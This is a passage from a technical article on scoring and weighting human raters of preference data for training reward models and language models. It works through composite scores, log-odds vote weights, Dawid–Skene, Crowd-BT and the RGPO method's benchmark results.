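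Penalties on pay need stronger evidence than penalties on weight. Prolific doesn't let researchers reject a submission because someone spent too little time on a particular page. Researchers can exclude a participant's data for missing an accuracy threshold they set themselves, but they still have to pay the participant. People who receive too many rejections lose access to the platform, so a faulty timer could also deprive them of future work. In *Why was my submission rejected?*, Prolific tells participants how to appeal, even against an automatic rejection for speed, and promises to overturn incorrect decisions. A developer that uses speed to set pay would need a similar process, with records detailed enough to show what happened during the disputed time.

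## How should the separate measures be combined into one score?

A developer may have several measures for each rater: accuracy on gold items, agreement with experts, consistency on repeated items and speed. To set the rater's weight, the system has to combine them into one number. Different ways of combining the same measurements can change which of two raters gets more weight.

### Two raters with the same weighted sum

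The simplest rule multiplies each measure by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose a developer chooses

$$S = 0.5\,G + 0.3\,E + 0.2\,T$$

where *G* is gold accuracy, *E* is expert agreement and *T* is the share of labels that took at least a minimum reading time. Two invented raters, Eli and Fay, get the same score.

| | Gold accuracy | Expert agreement | Speed | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
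| Eli | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.475 + 0.180 + 0.080 = 0.735 |
| Fay | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.375 + 0.210 + 0.150 = 0.735 |

In the coin-toss model, Eli's gold accuracy implies a commitment level of 0.9 and Fay's implies 0.5, so Fay guesses on half of all items. Relative to Eli, Fay loses 0.10 on gold accuracy but gains 0.03 on expert agreement and 0.07 on speed, so their combined scores are equal.

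The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to indices that rank countries, explains why this happens. The weights in a sum are rates of exchange between the measures, although people usually think of them as measures of importance. With weights of 0.5 for gold accuracy and 0.2 for speed, a rater can make up for one lost point of accuracy with two and a half points of speed, and a developer who wouldn't accept that trade shouldn't use those weights.

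The tie also depends on the exact weights. If the developer moves 0.1 of the weight from speed to gold accuracy, Eli leads 0.79 to 0.735. Moving 0.1 from gold accuracy to speed puts Fay ahead, 0.735 to 0.68.

### Products, minimums and pass marks

Other rules make it harder for a good result on one measure to offset a bad one. The table applies four of them to Eli and Fay.

| Rule | Eli | Fay |
|---|---|---|
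| Product of the three measures | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Weighted product, G<sup>0.5</sup> × E<sup>0.3</sup> × T<sup>0.2</sup> | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Pass marks: 0.80 for gold, 0.55 for experts, 0.30 for speed | Passes | Fails on gold |

The products and the minimum all rank Fay above Eli, even though Fay is less accurate, because Eli's one low score, for speed, pulls down the combined score. A minimum makes sense only if a low score on any single measure is enough reason to distrust a rater. Gold accuracy close to 50% meets that condition, but a fast pace doesn't, since some careful people read quickly.

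The measures must also be on the same scale for their minimum to be meaningful. An expert agreement of 0.60 may be close to the most a careful rater can reach on matters of taste, while a gold accuracy of 0.60 is close to guessing.

Ghafouri and colleagues list three ways to build a reliability score from four kinds of consistency: across time, across different wordings, across the order of the responses, and across items that involve the same value. A developer can take a weighted average, take the minimum, or check the four in sequence. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test which works best.

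Using the lowest result as the score tends to underrate raters, because some results fall below a rater's true consistency by chance. If a rater's true consistency is 0.85 on all four checks and each check uses 20 items, the lowest result will average about 0.77. Adding a fifth check would lower that average further, even though the rater hasn't changed.

Pass-or-fail checks are common in practice because they are easy to run and explain. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, described earlier, admitted only people in the platform's second accuracy level. They then had to get at least 70% of the test questions right, and the system removed anyone who finished a page in under 180 seconds. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped incomplete response pairs and the work of people who failed attention checks or behaved abnormally, which removed 151 of 972 judgements,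 or 16%.

Small error rates add up when raters must pass several checks. A careful rater with a 95% chance of passing each of four independent checks has only an 81% chance of passing all four. A pass mark also discards most of the information in a measure. With a 70% pass mark on 20 gold items, a rater with 13 right answers gets no weight, while a rater with 14 gets the same weight as one with 20.

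The order of the checks doesn't affect who passes all of them, but it affects the total resources used, so checks that need fewer resources should come early. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest testing consistency over time before consistency across wordings, because they take inconsistency over time as a sign that the rater has no preference and inconsistency across wordings as a sign that the rater forms one on the spot.

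### When a small weight has a large effect

A measure's influence on a weighted sum depends on both its stated weight and how much raters differ on it. Suppose the standard deviation across raters is 0.05 for gold accuracy, 0.08 for expert agreement and 0.25 for speed, and the three are uncorrelated. Each measure then adds (weight × standard deviation)² to the variance of the score. Speed has a stated weight of 20% but accounts for 68% of the variance, so it largely determines the ranking.

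Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, found the same problem in published indices. They examined six, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two university league tables, and measured how much of the variation in the final score each component explained. That share often differed greatly from the component's declared importance.

Dividing each measure by its standard deviation before adding them solves part of the problem. In the example, gold accuracy would then account for about two thirds of the variance and speed for about a tenth. But if raters' gold scores differ mainly by luck, as scores on 20 items often do, dividing by the standard deviation increases the effect of that luck on the combined score.

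Overlap between measures also changes their influence. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* warns that two closely related measures act like one measure with their combined weight. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) similarly notes that when every component has the same weight, those that correlate strongly with the others contribute more to the differences in the total. Suppose a developer standardises gold accuracy, expert agreement, repeat consistency and speed, and gives each a weight of one quarter. If the first three correlate at 0.6 with one another and not at all with speed, together they account for 87% of the variance in the combined score and speed accounts for 13%. Changing the weights may not fix this. Paruolo and colleagues found that, because of correlations in the data, often no set of positive weights could give components their stated importance.

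However, correlation alone doesn't show that one measure is redundant. In an example from the OECD handbook, the share of a country's firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but they may still describe different things. Similarly, gold accuracy and expert agreement could be closely correlated across a group of raters while only expert agreement shows who can find a subtle error in a proof.

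### Pooling measures of the same thing

If several measures reflect the same quality, the developer can combine them into one estimate of it instead of choosing weights by judgement. In the coin-toss model, gold accuracy, expert agreement and repeat consistency all rise with the commitment level η. The developer can therefore estimate η from each measure separately, and should give more weight to the more precise estimates.

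Suppose Eli and Fay have each answered 20 gold items, and an expert has checked 50 of their other labels. On this material a fully careful rater would agree with the expert 73% of the time, so the constant *c̄* from the formula for expert agreement is 0.46. The two estimates are

$$\hat\eta_{\text{gold}} = 2G - 1, \qquad \hat\eta_{\text{expert}} = \frac{2E - 1}{\bar c}$$

For a rater whose true η is 0.8, the standard error is about 0.13 for the estimate from gold accuracy and 0.29 for the one from expert agreement. Statisticians usually weight estimates by one over the square of the standard error, which gives gold accuracy 82% of the weight and expert agreement 18%.

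| | Estimate from gold items | Estimate from expert checks | Pooled estimate of η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Fay | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.57 |

Eli now comes out well ahead. The gap between Eli's two estimates may be chance, since 50 expert checks are few, or Eli may be careful but have different tastes from the expert. Pooling can't distinguish these explanations, and it depends on a good outside estimate of *c̄*. A developer who thinks the gap reflects taste should leave expert agreement out of the score for that kind of item.

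Speed doesn't fit into this calculation, because converting a response time to η requires assumptions about reading pace and difficulty. A developer could use response times to decide which raters get extra gold items, or fit a model to check whether they add any information.

### How CROWDLAB sets its own weights

*CROWDLAB* (Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, 2022) estimates the weights from the data. It is designed for datasets in which several people sort items, such as photographs, into categories. It uses a trained classifier, which estimates the probability of each category, as additional evidence about the right answer.

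The method first combines the classifier's probabilities with the raters' labels to get a consensus answer and a probability for each possible label. It then scores each rater by

$$\text{score} = \bar w\,Q + (1 - \bar w)\,A$$

Here *A* is how often the rater agrees with the consensus on items with more than one label, and *Q* is the average probability that the combined estimate gives to the rater's labels. Disagreeing with the consensus lowers a rater's *Q* less when the answer is in doubt than when it is nearly certain. This would be useful for preference labels, where many comparisons are close.

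The weight *w̄* depends on how reliable the classifier is compared with the average rater. CROWDLAB measures each rater's reliability against a baseline *b*, the accuracy of always giving the most common label:

$$w = 1 - \frac{1 - s}{1 - b}$$

where *s* is how often the rater agrees with others. The formula has the same form as kappa. In a two-way comparison with shuffled responses, *b* is about one half and *w* becomes 2*s* − 1, so someone who agrees with others only half the time gets a weight of zero.

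The classifier gets a similar weight, multiplied by the square root of the average number of labels per item, while the raters' combined weight grows in proportion to that average. Suppose a classifier matches the consensus 80% of the time, raters agree with one another 75% of the time and *b* is one half. With an average of four labels per item, the classifier's share, *w̄*, is 1.2/(1.2 + 2.0), or about 0.38. With nine labels it falls to 0.29, so the score relies more on agreement between raters, which is better evidence when there are more labels per item.

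Goh and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs that many people had sorted into ten categories. To make the task realistic, they built a hard subset. They started with the 25 least accurate raters and added better ones until every image had at least one label, which took 511 raters. They checked how well each scoring method ranked raters by true accuracy. CROWDLAB did best overall, and a version of it that gave every rater the same weight in the consensus did worse.

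Preference comparisons often have no right answer, unlike photographs of cats and lorries. A reward model would have to replace the classifier, and raters who share its biases would score well on *Q*. *A* is also inflated when an item has few labels, because each rater's own vote helps to form the consensus. Under a simple majority vote, three raters who chose by tossing coins would each agree with the majority 75% of the time.

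### How much should each vote count?

A score can rank raters correctly and still give a good rater's vote too much or too little weight. If a comparison has a right answer and each rater's accuracy is known, probability theory gives the best weights.

Suppose that either response is equally likely to be the right answer before anyone votes, which shuffling the responses ensures. A rater with accuracy *a* picks the first response with probability *a* if it is right and with probability 1 − *a* if it is wrong. A vote for the first response therefore multiplies the odds that it is right by *a*/(1 − *a*), and a vote for the second divides them by the same amount. If raters make their errors independently, the system can multiply these factors together for all the votes. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote counts for

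$$w = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

which is called the log-odds of the rater being right. The response with the larger total is the more likely answer. As Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, recount, Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that no other way of combining the votes is right more often under these assumptions.

The rule can give a different result from another that seems just as natural. Suppose one rater who is 90% accurate prefers response A, and two who are each 70% accurate prefer response B.

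| Weight for each vote | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 2 | B |
| Accuracy, *a* | 0.90 | 1.40 | B |
| Accuracy above chance, *a* − ½ | 0.40 | 0.40 | Tie |
| Log-odds, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)) | 2.20 | 1.69 | A |

The odds in favour of A are 9 to 5.44, so A is the right answer 62% of the time. Weighting raters in proportion to their accuracy gives B as the answer, because less accurate raters get too much influence. If a third rater with 70% accuracy also preferred B, the log-odds total for B would be 2.54, compared with 2.20 for A, and B would win.

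*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version for questions with any number of options. The paper is about combining answers from language models, but the same mathematics applies to people. With two options, the best weight for a rater is found by applying the inverse of the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula to the rater's accuracy. If everyone is equally accurate, the rule reduces to a plain majority vote, so weighting helps only when raters differ in accuracy.

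Another problem with the formula Qiang and colleagues use to weight votes by accuracy is that it divides by the number of raters instead of by their total weight. The sum being divided is the weight of the raters who say that two database entries match. If ten raters all have an accuracy of 0.7 and seven of them say "match", the score is 0.49, which is below the system's default threshold of 50% even though a clear majority said yes. Dividing by the total weight would give 0.70.

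#### Close comparisons and shared mistakes

Accuracy on gold items exaggerates how much raters differ on close comparisons. In the coin-toss model, the rater with 90% gold accuracy has an η of 0.8, and the two with 70% each have an η of 0.4. On a comparison where careful people split 70 to 30, the first rater has a 66% chance of picking the more popular response, and the other two each have a 58% chance. The log-odds of these chances are 0.66 for the first rater and 0.65 for the other two combined, so the two sides almost tie. Weights proportional to η, or to *a* − ½, therefore work better for close comparisons, while log-odds weights based on gold accuracy suit clear ones.

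The assumption most likely to fail is that raters' errors are independent. Suppose three raters with 80% accuracy prefer the longer response and one with 90% accuracy prefers the shorter. The log-odds rule favours the longer response by 4.16 to 2.20. If the three always make the same mistakes because they all pick the longer text, they provide only as much evidence as one rater, and the shorter response should win by 2.20 to 1.39. Joglekar and colleagues note that collusion also makes raters' errors dependent.

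A rater who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so the rule counts each of their votes for the other response. This is correct if the rater has misread the instructions and always chooses the worse response, but it makes little sense for a rater whose tastes differ from those reflected in the answer key. A developer can set negative weights to zero and find out why those raters disagree with the key.

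### Raters with few gold items

The log-odds rule requires each rater's true accuracy, but usually only an estimate from a short test is available. A new rater who gets five out of five gold items right has a measured accuracy of 100%, so the rule gives them infinite weight, which would let them overrule everyone else.

The usual remedy is to start from what the developer knows about raters in general. A beta distribution describes how likely each possible accuracy is before the test. Beta(8, 2) has an average of 0.8 and has the same effect as giving every rater ten imaginary gold items, eight right and two wrong. After *k* right answers out of *m*, the adjusted accuracy is

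$$\hat a = \frac{8 + k}{10 + m}$$

| Gold result | Measured accuracy | Adjusted accuracy | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No items yet | None | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.87 |
| 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 1.87 |
| 95 of 100 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 2.69 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The rater with 95 right out of 100 now ranks above the one with five out of five, and five out of five counts the same as 18 out of 20. Berend and Kontorovich proved that the log-odds of the adjusted accuracy are the best possible weights if the beta distribution correctly describes the raters.

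They also compared three kinds of weight in simulations with five raters: log-odds of the measured accuracy, log-odds of the adjusted accuracy, and measured accuracy minus one half. When they drew the raters' true accuracies uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the adjusted weights did best at every test length. The unadjusted log-odds needed about 60 test items per rater to beat the simple subtraction. In another simulation, where they chose accuracies to favour the log-odds rule, the unadjusted log-odds needed about 13 items to beat both alternatives. A project that has only 10 or 20 gold items per rater should therefore not use unadjusted log-odds.

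The starting distribution matters most for raters about whom there is least evidence. Beta(8, 2) implies that only about 2% of raters have an accuracy below 50%. If a fifth of the workforce guesses, this distribution is too generous. It still gives some influence to a rater with a guesser's score, as the last row of the table shows. Developers can estimate a better starting distribution from earlier raters on the same task.

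Some systems use the lower end of a confidence interval instead, which gives new raters much lower scores. Jung and Lease (2015), in *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, used an exact interval. At the 95% level, its lower end is 48% for five right out of five and 89% for 95 out of 100. The system would treat a new rater who got all five right as no more accurate than someone who guesses. Using the lower end makes more sense when the developer is choosing whom to trust with unchecked work, because overrating someone is then a worse mistake than underrating them.

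Uncertainty about raters' reliability also affects how many of them to keep. In the simulations in *Cheaper and Better*, 31 raters answered ten control questions each and labelled 1,000 items. One selection rule used the measured reliabilities unadjusted, while another penalised raters whose reliability was uncertain. The rule without the penalty kept slightly more raters and produced slightly less accurate answers.

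### Different subjects

A rater who is reliable at one task may not be reliable at another. Swanson, Lukin and colleagues (2017) make this point about workers' general ratings on Amazon Mechanical Turk in *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues*. If a rater is excellent on cooking questions but poor on code, a single score would give too much weight to their code labels and too little to their cooking labels.

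Scoring each subject separately solves this but leaves few gold items per subject. One compromise starts each subject's score from the rater's overall accuracy. Suppose a rater gets 90% of all gold items right but only three of six on mathematics. If the overall figure counts as ten imaginary items, nine of them right, the mathematics score is (9 + 3)/(10 + 6), or 0.75. The rater's log-odds weight on mathematics is then 1.10, half of the 2.20 that 90% accuracy would give. As the rater answers more mathematics gold items, the overall figure affects the mathematics score less.

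The developer still has to choose the subjects. A broad subject such as "science" can hide the difference between a chemist and a biologist, but if the subjects are too narrow, almost every score stays close to the overall figure.

### Old evidence

A rater's accuracy can change, so recent gold items may deserve more weight than old ones. The usual method multiplies the weight of every past result by a number λ slightly below 1 each time a new gold result arrives.

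Suppose a rater got 45 of the first 50 gold items right and then only five of the last ten. Weighting all 60 items equally gives a score of 83%. With λ = 0.98 the score is about 80%, and with λ = 0.9 it is about 64%. The score responds much faster to the decline with the lower λ, but it is less precise. Over a long record, a score with λ = 0.9 is as precise as one based on 19 equally weighted items, compared with 99 for λ = 0.98. For a rater with a steady accuracy of 90%, the score would have a standard deviation of about seven percentage points with λ = 0.9 and three with λ = 0.98.

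The long-running projects that Hata and colleagues studied suggest that older evidence should lose weight slowly, since the typical worker's accuracy changed by only about three points over months. However, those workers had stayed on the projects, and a score that changes slowly would be slow to reflect that someone had suddenly stopped trying. A developer could use a slow-changing score for weighting and a fast-changing one to trigger extra checks.

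Jung and Lease tested when to use a limited number of gold items. They took records from 49 people, who had each made about 134 judgements of whether web pages were relevant to a search, and trained a separate model for each person to predict whether their next judgement would be right. They compared using all the gold items at the start with using ten at the start and spreading the rest over the remaining work.

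| Gold items per person | All at the start | Spread over time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 56.1% | 58.6% |
| 20 | 59.6% | 61.3% |
| 25 | 64.3% | 64.4% |
| 60 | 75.2% | 75.9% |

Spreading the gold items out helped when there were fewer than 25, and helped most for people whose accuracy changed over time. For judgements without a gold answer, Jung and Lease also trained the model on an estimate of whether each was right. Giving these estimates less weight the longer it had been since the last gold item improved predictions by a further 0.2 to 1.1 points when the gold items were spread over time, and by 0.7 to 1.6 points when they all came at the start. These gains are small, and the best versions still needed dozens of gold items to come close to the 80.7% possible when every judgement had a known answer.

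### Fitting a model to predict accuracy

A developer with enough raters can let data set the weights by training a model to predict how each rater will do on gold items that played no part in the score. Logistic regression is a natural choice:

$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a} = b_0 + b_1 G + b_2 E + b_3 T$$

Here *a* is the rater's accuracy on the held-out gold items, and fitting the model finds the values of *b* that best predict it. With invented values of −2, 4, 0.5 and 0.3 for *b*, the predicted accuracy is 90% for Eli and 83% for Fay. The left-hand side is the log-odds, so the prediction can be used directly as a vote weight, whereas a weighted sum of 0.735 can't because it does not represent a probability.

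This approach also accounts for overlap between the measures. If expert agreement adds no information beyond gold accuracy, its coefficient will be close to zero. The same is true of speed, so its coefficient is a fair test of whether the score should include a speed penalty.

With 50 raters and several related measures, the fitted coefficients could change a great deal if the developer hired 50 different people. Fast work might even get a positive weight just because the sample happened to include a few quick experts.

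*Towards Long-term Annotators* (2023) describes a model for a commercial labelling platform. The model can use raters' past accuracy, education and age, as well as the task's field and estimated difficulty. Weighting raters' preferences by age would build a demographic bias into the labels, even if age predicted accuracy on gold items. The model also uses the standard deviation of a rater's right and wrong answers as a sign of stability. But this equals √(*a*(1 − *a*)), where *a* is the rater's accuracy, so it adds no information beyond accuracy. Comparing a rater's accuracy from week to week would be a better test of stability.

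Adding more signals to a combined score doesn't always improve it. In *The COVID-19 Infodemic* (2020), crowd workers judged whether statements about the pandemic were true. Some of their behaviour and background was related to the quality of their work, so the researchers tried giving more weight to people with promising questionnaire answers or high scores on a test of reflective thinking. The combined judgements agreed with experts about as closely as before.

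### Testing the score on held-out gold items

Whichever rule the developer chooses, gold items that the score has never used can test it. The procedure takes five steps:

1. Divide the gold items into three sets, so that no item appears in more than one. Where possible, put later items in the second and third sets, since the score has to predict future work.
2. Calculate every rater's measures from the first set and the other records, and apply several candidate rules.
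3. Compare the rules on the second set. The candidates should include gold accuracy alone and equal weights for everyone.
4. Change the chosen weights slightly and see how many raters move up or down.
5. Test the winning rule once on the third set. A developer who tries 50 sets of weights will find one that fits the second set by luck.

The right comparison depends on what the score is for. To choose raters, the developer can calculate the rank correlation between scores and held-out accuracy, as Goh and colleagues did with true accuracy. To set log-odds weights, the developer needs the predicted accuracies themselves to be right, so raters with a predicted accuracy of 90% should get about 90% of new items right. To combine votes, the developer can count how often the weighted vote gives the correct answer.

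Equal weights often work about as well as more complex ones. Swanson and colleagues weighted each rater's vote by their average agreement (kappa) with other raters to identify sarcastic online replies. They also tried two more elaborate methods, but none of the three gave clearly better results than a simple majority. They had collected up to 25 labels per reply, and a majority of that many is reliable without weighting. If each rater is independently right 70% of the time, a majority vote of 25 raters is right 98% of the time, compared with 84% for five raters. Better weights can improve accuracy more when each comparison has only three or five labels.

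If the second set has few items per rater, even a perfect score will have a correlation well below 1 with measured accuracy. Suppose raters' true accuracies average 85% with a standard deviation of eight points. Chance errors then limit the correlation between true and measured accuracy to about 0.7 with 20 items per rater and about 0.9 with 100. The number of raters also matters. With 50 raters, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.68, so such a test could distinguish two candidate rules only if they differed a lot.

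Dividing the gold items also leaves fewer for scoring. A rater who labels 1,000 comparisons and sees 32 gold items, as the square-root rule suggests, would have only about ten in each set. The developer can make better use of them through cross-validation, setting aside a different fifth each time, scoring raters on the rest and averaging the results. It is still best to keep a separate set for the final test.

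Held-out gold items have the same limits as the gold items used for scoring. If they are too easy or contain a reward model's biases, a flawed score can still pass the test. Developers should also look at the results separately for each subject and group of raters. If a score predicts 80% accuracy for a group that gets 90% right, it gives that group too little weight, even if its average error across all raters is small.

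## Does weighting raters improve the trained model?

A score that predicts how well raters will label new gold items may still not improve the trained model when used as a weight. Developers can use rater weights to combine several people's labels for one comparison or to multiply a comparison's term in the training loss, which correct different mistakes.

### Combined labels and weighted losses

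Weights can change which response wins the vote when several people have labelled a comparison, which may keep a wrong label out of training. If only one person has labelled it, a weight can only reduce that label's effect.

In the earlier example, the reward model scores the dancing response one point above the board-games response, and a label for board games produces a correction of 0.73 in the wrong direction. Halving the rater's weight reduces the correction to about 0.37, still in the wrong direction. If the rater is 70% accurate, it also halves the influence of the 700 correct labels in every 1,000, along with that of the 300 wrong ones.

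Picking out the 300 wrong labels is much harder. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculated how well anyone could do it from one label per comparison. Suppose a label is equally likely to be faithful or reversed, and the developer somehow knows the true reward gap *d* between the responses. The developer will still misjudge the label with probability

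$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

which is 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3. Finding every reversed label requires gaps that grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For 10,000 comparisons that means a gap of about 9, at which only one careful rater in 10,000 would choose the worse response.

A single weight per rater also ignores differences between items. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous prompts attract more disagreement, so some of a rater's labels are more doubtful than others. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* instead adjusts the Bradley–Terry formula for how closely a rater's answer is expected to match their true preference. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted models gave more value to factual accuracy than existing methods did.

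### Dawid–Skene: scoring raters without an answer key

Developers can estimate rater accuracy without gold items if several people label each comparison. Dawid and Skene developed the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) to measure errors in patient records when nobody knew the patient's true response. It uses expectation–maximisation, the same alternating procedure that Cai and Li applied to chatbot users. The procedure guesses the right answers from the votes, uses those guesses to estimate each rater's accuracy, and then uses the accuracies to improve the guesses.

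The table shows one round for four invented raters.

| Comparison | Gus | Hana | Ivo | Jun | Probability that A is right, from the votes | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 | B | B | B | A | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 3 | A | A | A | B | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 4 | B | B | A | B | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 5 | A | A | B | B | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Gus's expected number of right answers is 1 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 3.75 out of 5, so his estimated accuracy is 75%. Hana's is the same, Ivo's is 65% and Jun's is 55%. The corresponding odds of being right are 3, 3, 1.86 and 1.22. On the fifth comparison, the odds in favour of A are therefore (3 × 3)/(1.86 × 1.22), or about 4 to 1, which breaks the tie. With the new probabilities, estimated accuracy rises to 89% for Gus and Hana and falls to 63% for Ivo and 43% for Jun. The rounds continue until the estimates stop changing.

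The example gives each rater one accuracy and treats A and B as equally likely to be right. The full method estimates how common each true answer is and a confusion matrix for each rater, which can represent someone who calls too many ties. According to Goh and colleagues, the usual way to turn this matrix into one score is to average its diagonal, which holds the rater's accuracy for each true answer.

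Gus and Hana's scores rise because they always agree. They would rise just as much if Hana had copied Gus.

### Crowd-BT: the same idea for comparisons

Dawid–Skene treats every comparison as a separate question. Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, gives each item a score, as Bradley–Terry does, and estimates an accuracy *a* for each rater at the same time. If *d* is the difference between the two scores, then

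$$P(\text{rater picks } y_1) = a\,\sigma(d) + (1-a)\,\sigma(-d)$$

Substituting *a* = ½ + η/2 turns this into the coin-toss model, so an accuracy of 0.9 corresponds to η = 0.8. Crowd-BT also allows *a* below ½, for a rater who tends to pick the worse response.

According to *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019), ordinary Bradley–Terry performs badly when raters differ in reliability. Crowd-BT's scores can drift to extremes when each item appears in few comparisons. To prevent this, it adds an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item, as judged by an imaginary perfect rater.

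In preference data, a response often appears in only one pair, so a separate score for each response would reveal little about the raters. A reward model can help because it gives similar texts similar scores, so evidence from one pair can be used to judge another.

### When most raters share a bias

Both methods can fail badly when a majority of raters make the same mistake. Suppose three of five raters always pick the longer response, the other two are always right, and the longer response is better in half of the comparisons. All five agree in that half, and in the other half the three who are wrong outvote the two who are right.

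Dawid–Skene starts from the votes and estimates that the biased raters are 80% accurate and the good raters 70%. After another round, the estimates are 96% and 54%. Eventually the biased raters' estimate approaches 100% and the good raters' approaches 50%, which is chance. A majority vote would have chosen the same wrong answers, but it would at least have recorded them as three-to-two splits.

Crowd-BT can fit the same labels by giving long responses high scores and the two good raters an *a* close to one half. Luo and colleagues point out that their own model has a related symmetry, since reversing every label and every reliability weight leaves the fit equally good. Their method avoids the reversed solution by starting from an ordinary DPO fit, which treats every label as correct. That works when most labels are right, but it can't correct a bias that most labels contain. Gold items can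 reveal such a bias if they include pairs in which the longer response is plainly worse.

### RGPO on two datasets

Huang and colleagues apply Dawid–Skene to language-model training in a method they call reliability-guided preference optimisation (RGPO), published in July 2026. It uses rater reliability in both of the places described above. First, it estimates whether the first response is better, the second is better or the two are tied, and it drops the ties. Then it multiplies each remaining comparison's loss by

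$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\tanh\frac{1-H}{\lambda}\right)$$

*H* is the entropy of the vote after weighting raters by reliability, and ranges from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split. The setting λ, normally 1, controls how much the multiplier varies. With four equally reliable raters, the multiplier is 0.88 for a unanimous vote, 0.59 for a three-to-one vote and 0.50 for a two-to-two vote.

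The team used helpfulness labels from MultiPref, which had 227 raters, and from 11,824 HelpSteer2 comparisons. They trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. SimPO doesn't use DPO's frozen copy of the starting model, and IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two responses. For each combination, they compared RGPO with ordinary training on labels in which every rater counted equally.

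AI judges then compared the models' answers with those of older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for a bias towards long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult questions. The table gives the percentages without and with RGPO, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant gain.

| Data and method | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
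|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.55 → 38.30* | 43.7 → 46.6* | 50.82 → 51.95 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.45 → 63.29* | 36.1 → 37.6 | 73.09 → 80.05* | 82.8 → 85.2* |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.04 → 42.94 | 51.9 → 53.1 | 54.56 → 55.82* | 81.3 → 80.9 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.78 → 31.82* | 35.0 → 36.7 | 44.34 → 46.42* | 74.8 → 76.9 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.62 → 40.32* | 6.1 → 26.1* | 31.01 → 38.46* | 56.7 → 64.9* |
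| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.72 → 38.78 | 40.0 → 41.8 | 47.56 → 48.19 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

RGPO raised 22 of the 24 scores, 12 of them significantly. Both declines were for Qwen on Arena-Hard and are small enough to be chance, since a score near 78% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.9 points.

The largest gains came where ordinary training had lowered scores the most. Llama scored 36.9% on Arena-Hard before preference training, 6.1% after training on HelpSteer2 with SimPO, and 26.1% with RGPO instead. Qwen started with a length-controlled win rate of 49.12% on AlpacaEval 2, and none of the three RGPO versions trained on HelpSteer2 reached it. Qwen would have scored better there with no preference training on that dataset than with weighted training.

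The team also trained with a single random seed, so the significance tests don't cover variation between training runs, which can matter. When Luo and colleagues repeated their own DPO experiments with three seeds, the standard deviation was often one or two points.

### Which part of RGPO helped?

Huang and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn, using DPO with Llama on MultiPref.

| Version | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard |
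|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.55 | 43.7 |
| Loss weights only | 35.77 | 42.5 |
| Re-estimated labels only | 37.48 | 45.4 |
| Both | 38.30 | 46.6 |

Most of the gain came from re-estimating the labels. Adding loss weights raised the score by about one more point, but loss weights alone barely changed the score on one benchmark and lowered it on the other.

Strong loss weights didn't work better than mild ones. When the team multiplied the loss by 1 − *H* directly, which gives an evenly split comparison no influence, the length-controlled win rate fell to 35.54%, the same as ordinary DPO. The best win rate, 39.08%, came with λ = 3, when the multiplier ranges only from 0.50 to 0.66. But the results didn't vary smoothly with λ, and values between 0.5 and 3 gave win rates from 36.07% to 39.08%, a spread slightly larger than RGPO's gain over DPO.

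#### More ties and fewer pairs

RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under the equal-weight vote, so it trained on 7,424 pairs instead of 9,177. On HelpSteer2, the share of ties rose from 12% to 32%. Some of the improvement may come from discarding disputed pairs, which a developer could do without knowing anything about the raters.

Huang and colleagues also report that RGPO made training faster. On MultiPref, RGPO left 19% fewer pairs to process, and DPO training with Llama took 19% less time, so the smaller dataset explains the saving, though they credit RGPO's focus on better data.

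The team tested one simpler filter, which dropped labels whose raters said they were unsure or guessing. The model trained on the remaining labels scored 36.08% on AlpacaEval 2 and 45.2% on Arena-Hard, below RGPO on both. However, the filter removed only 1,712 of 41,844 labels, or 4%. A fairer comparison would drop as many pairs as RGPO did, starting with those where an equal-weight vote was closest.

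#### Who was being scored?

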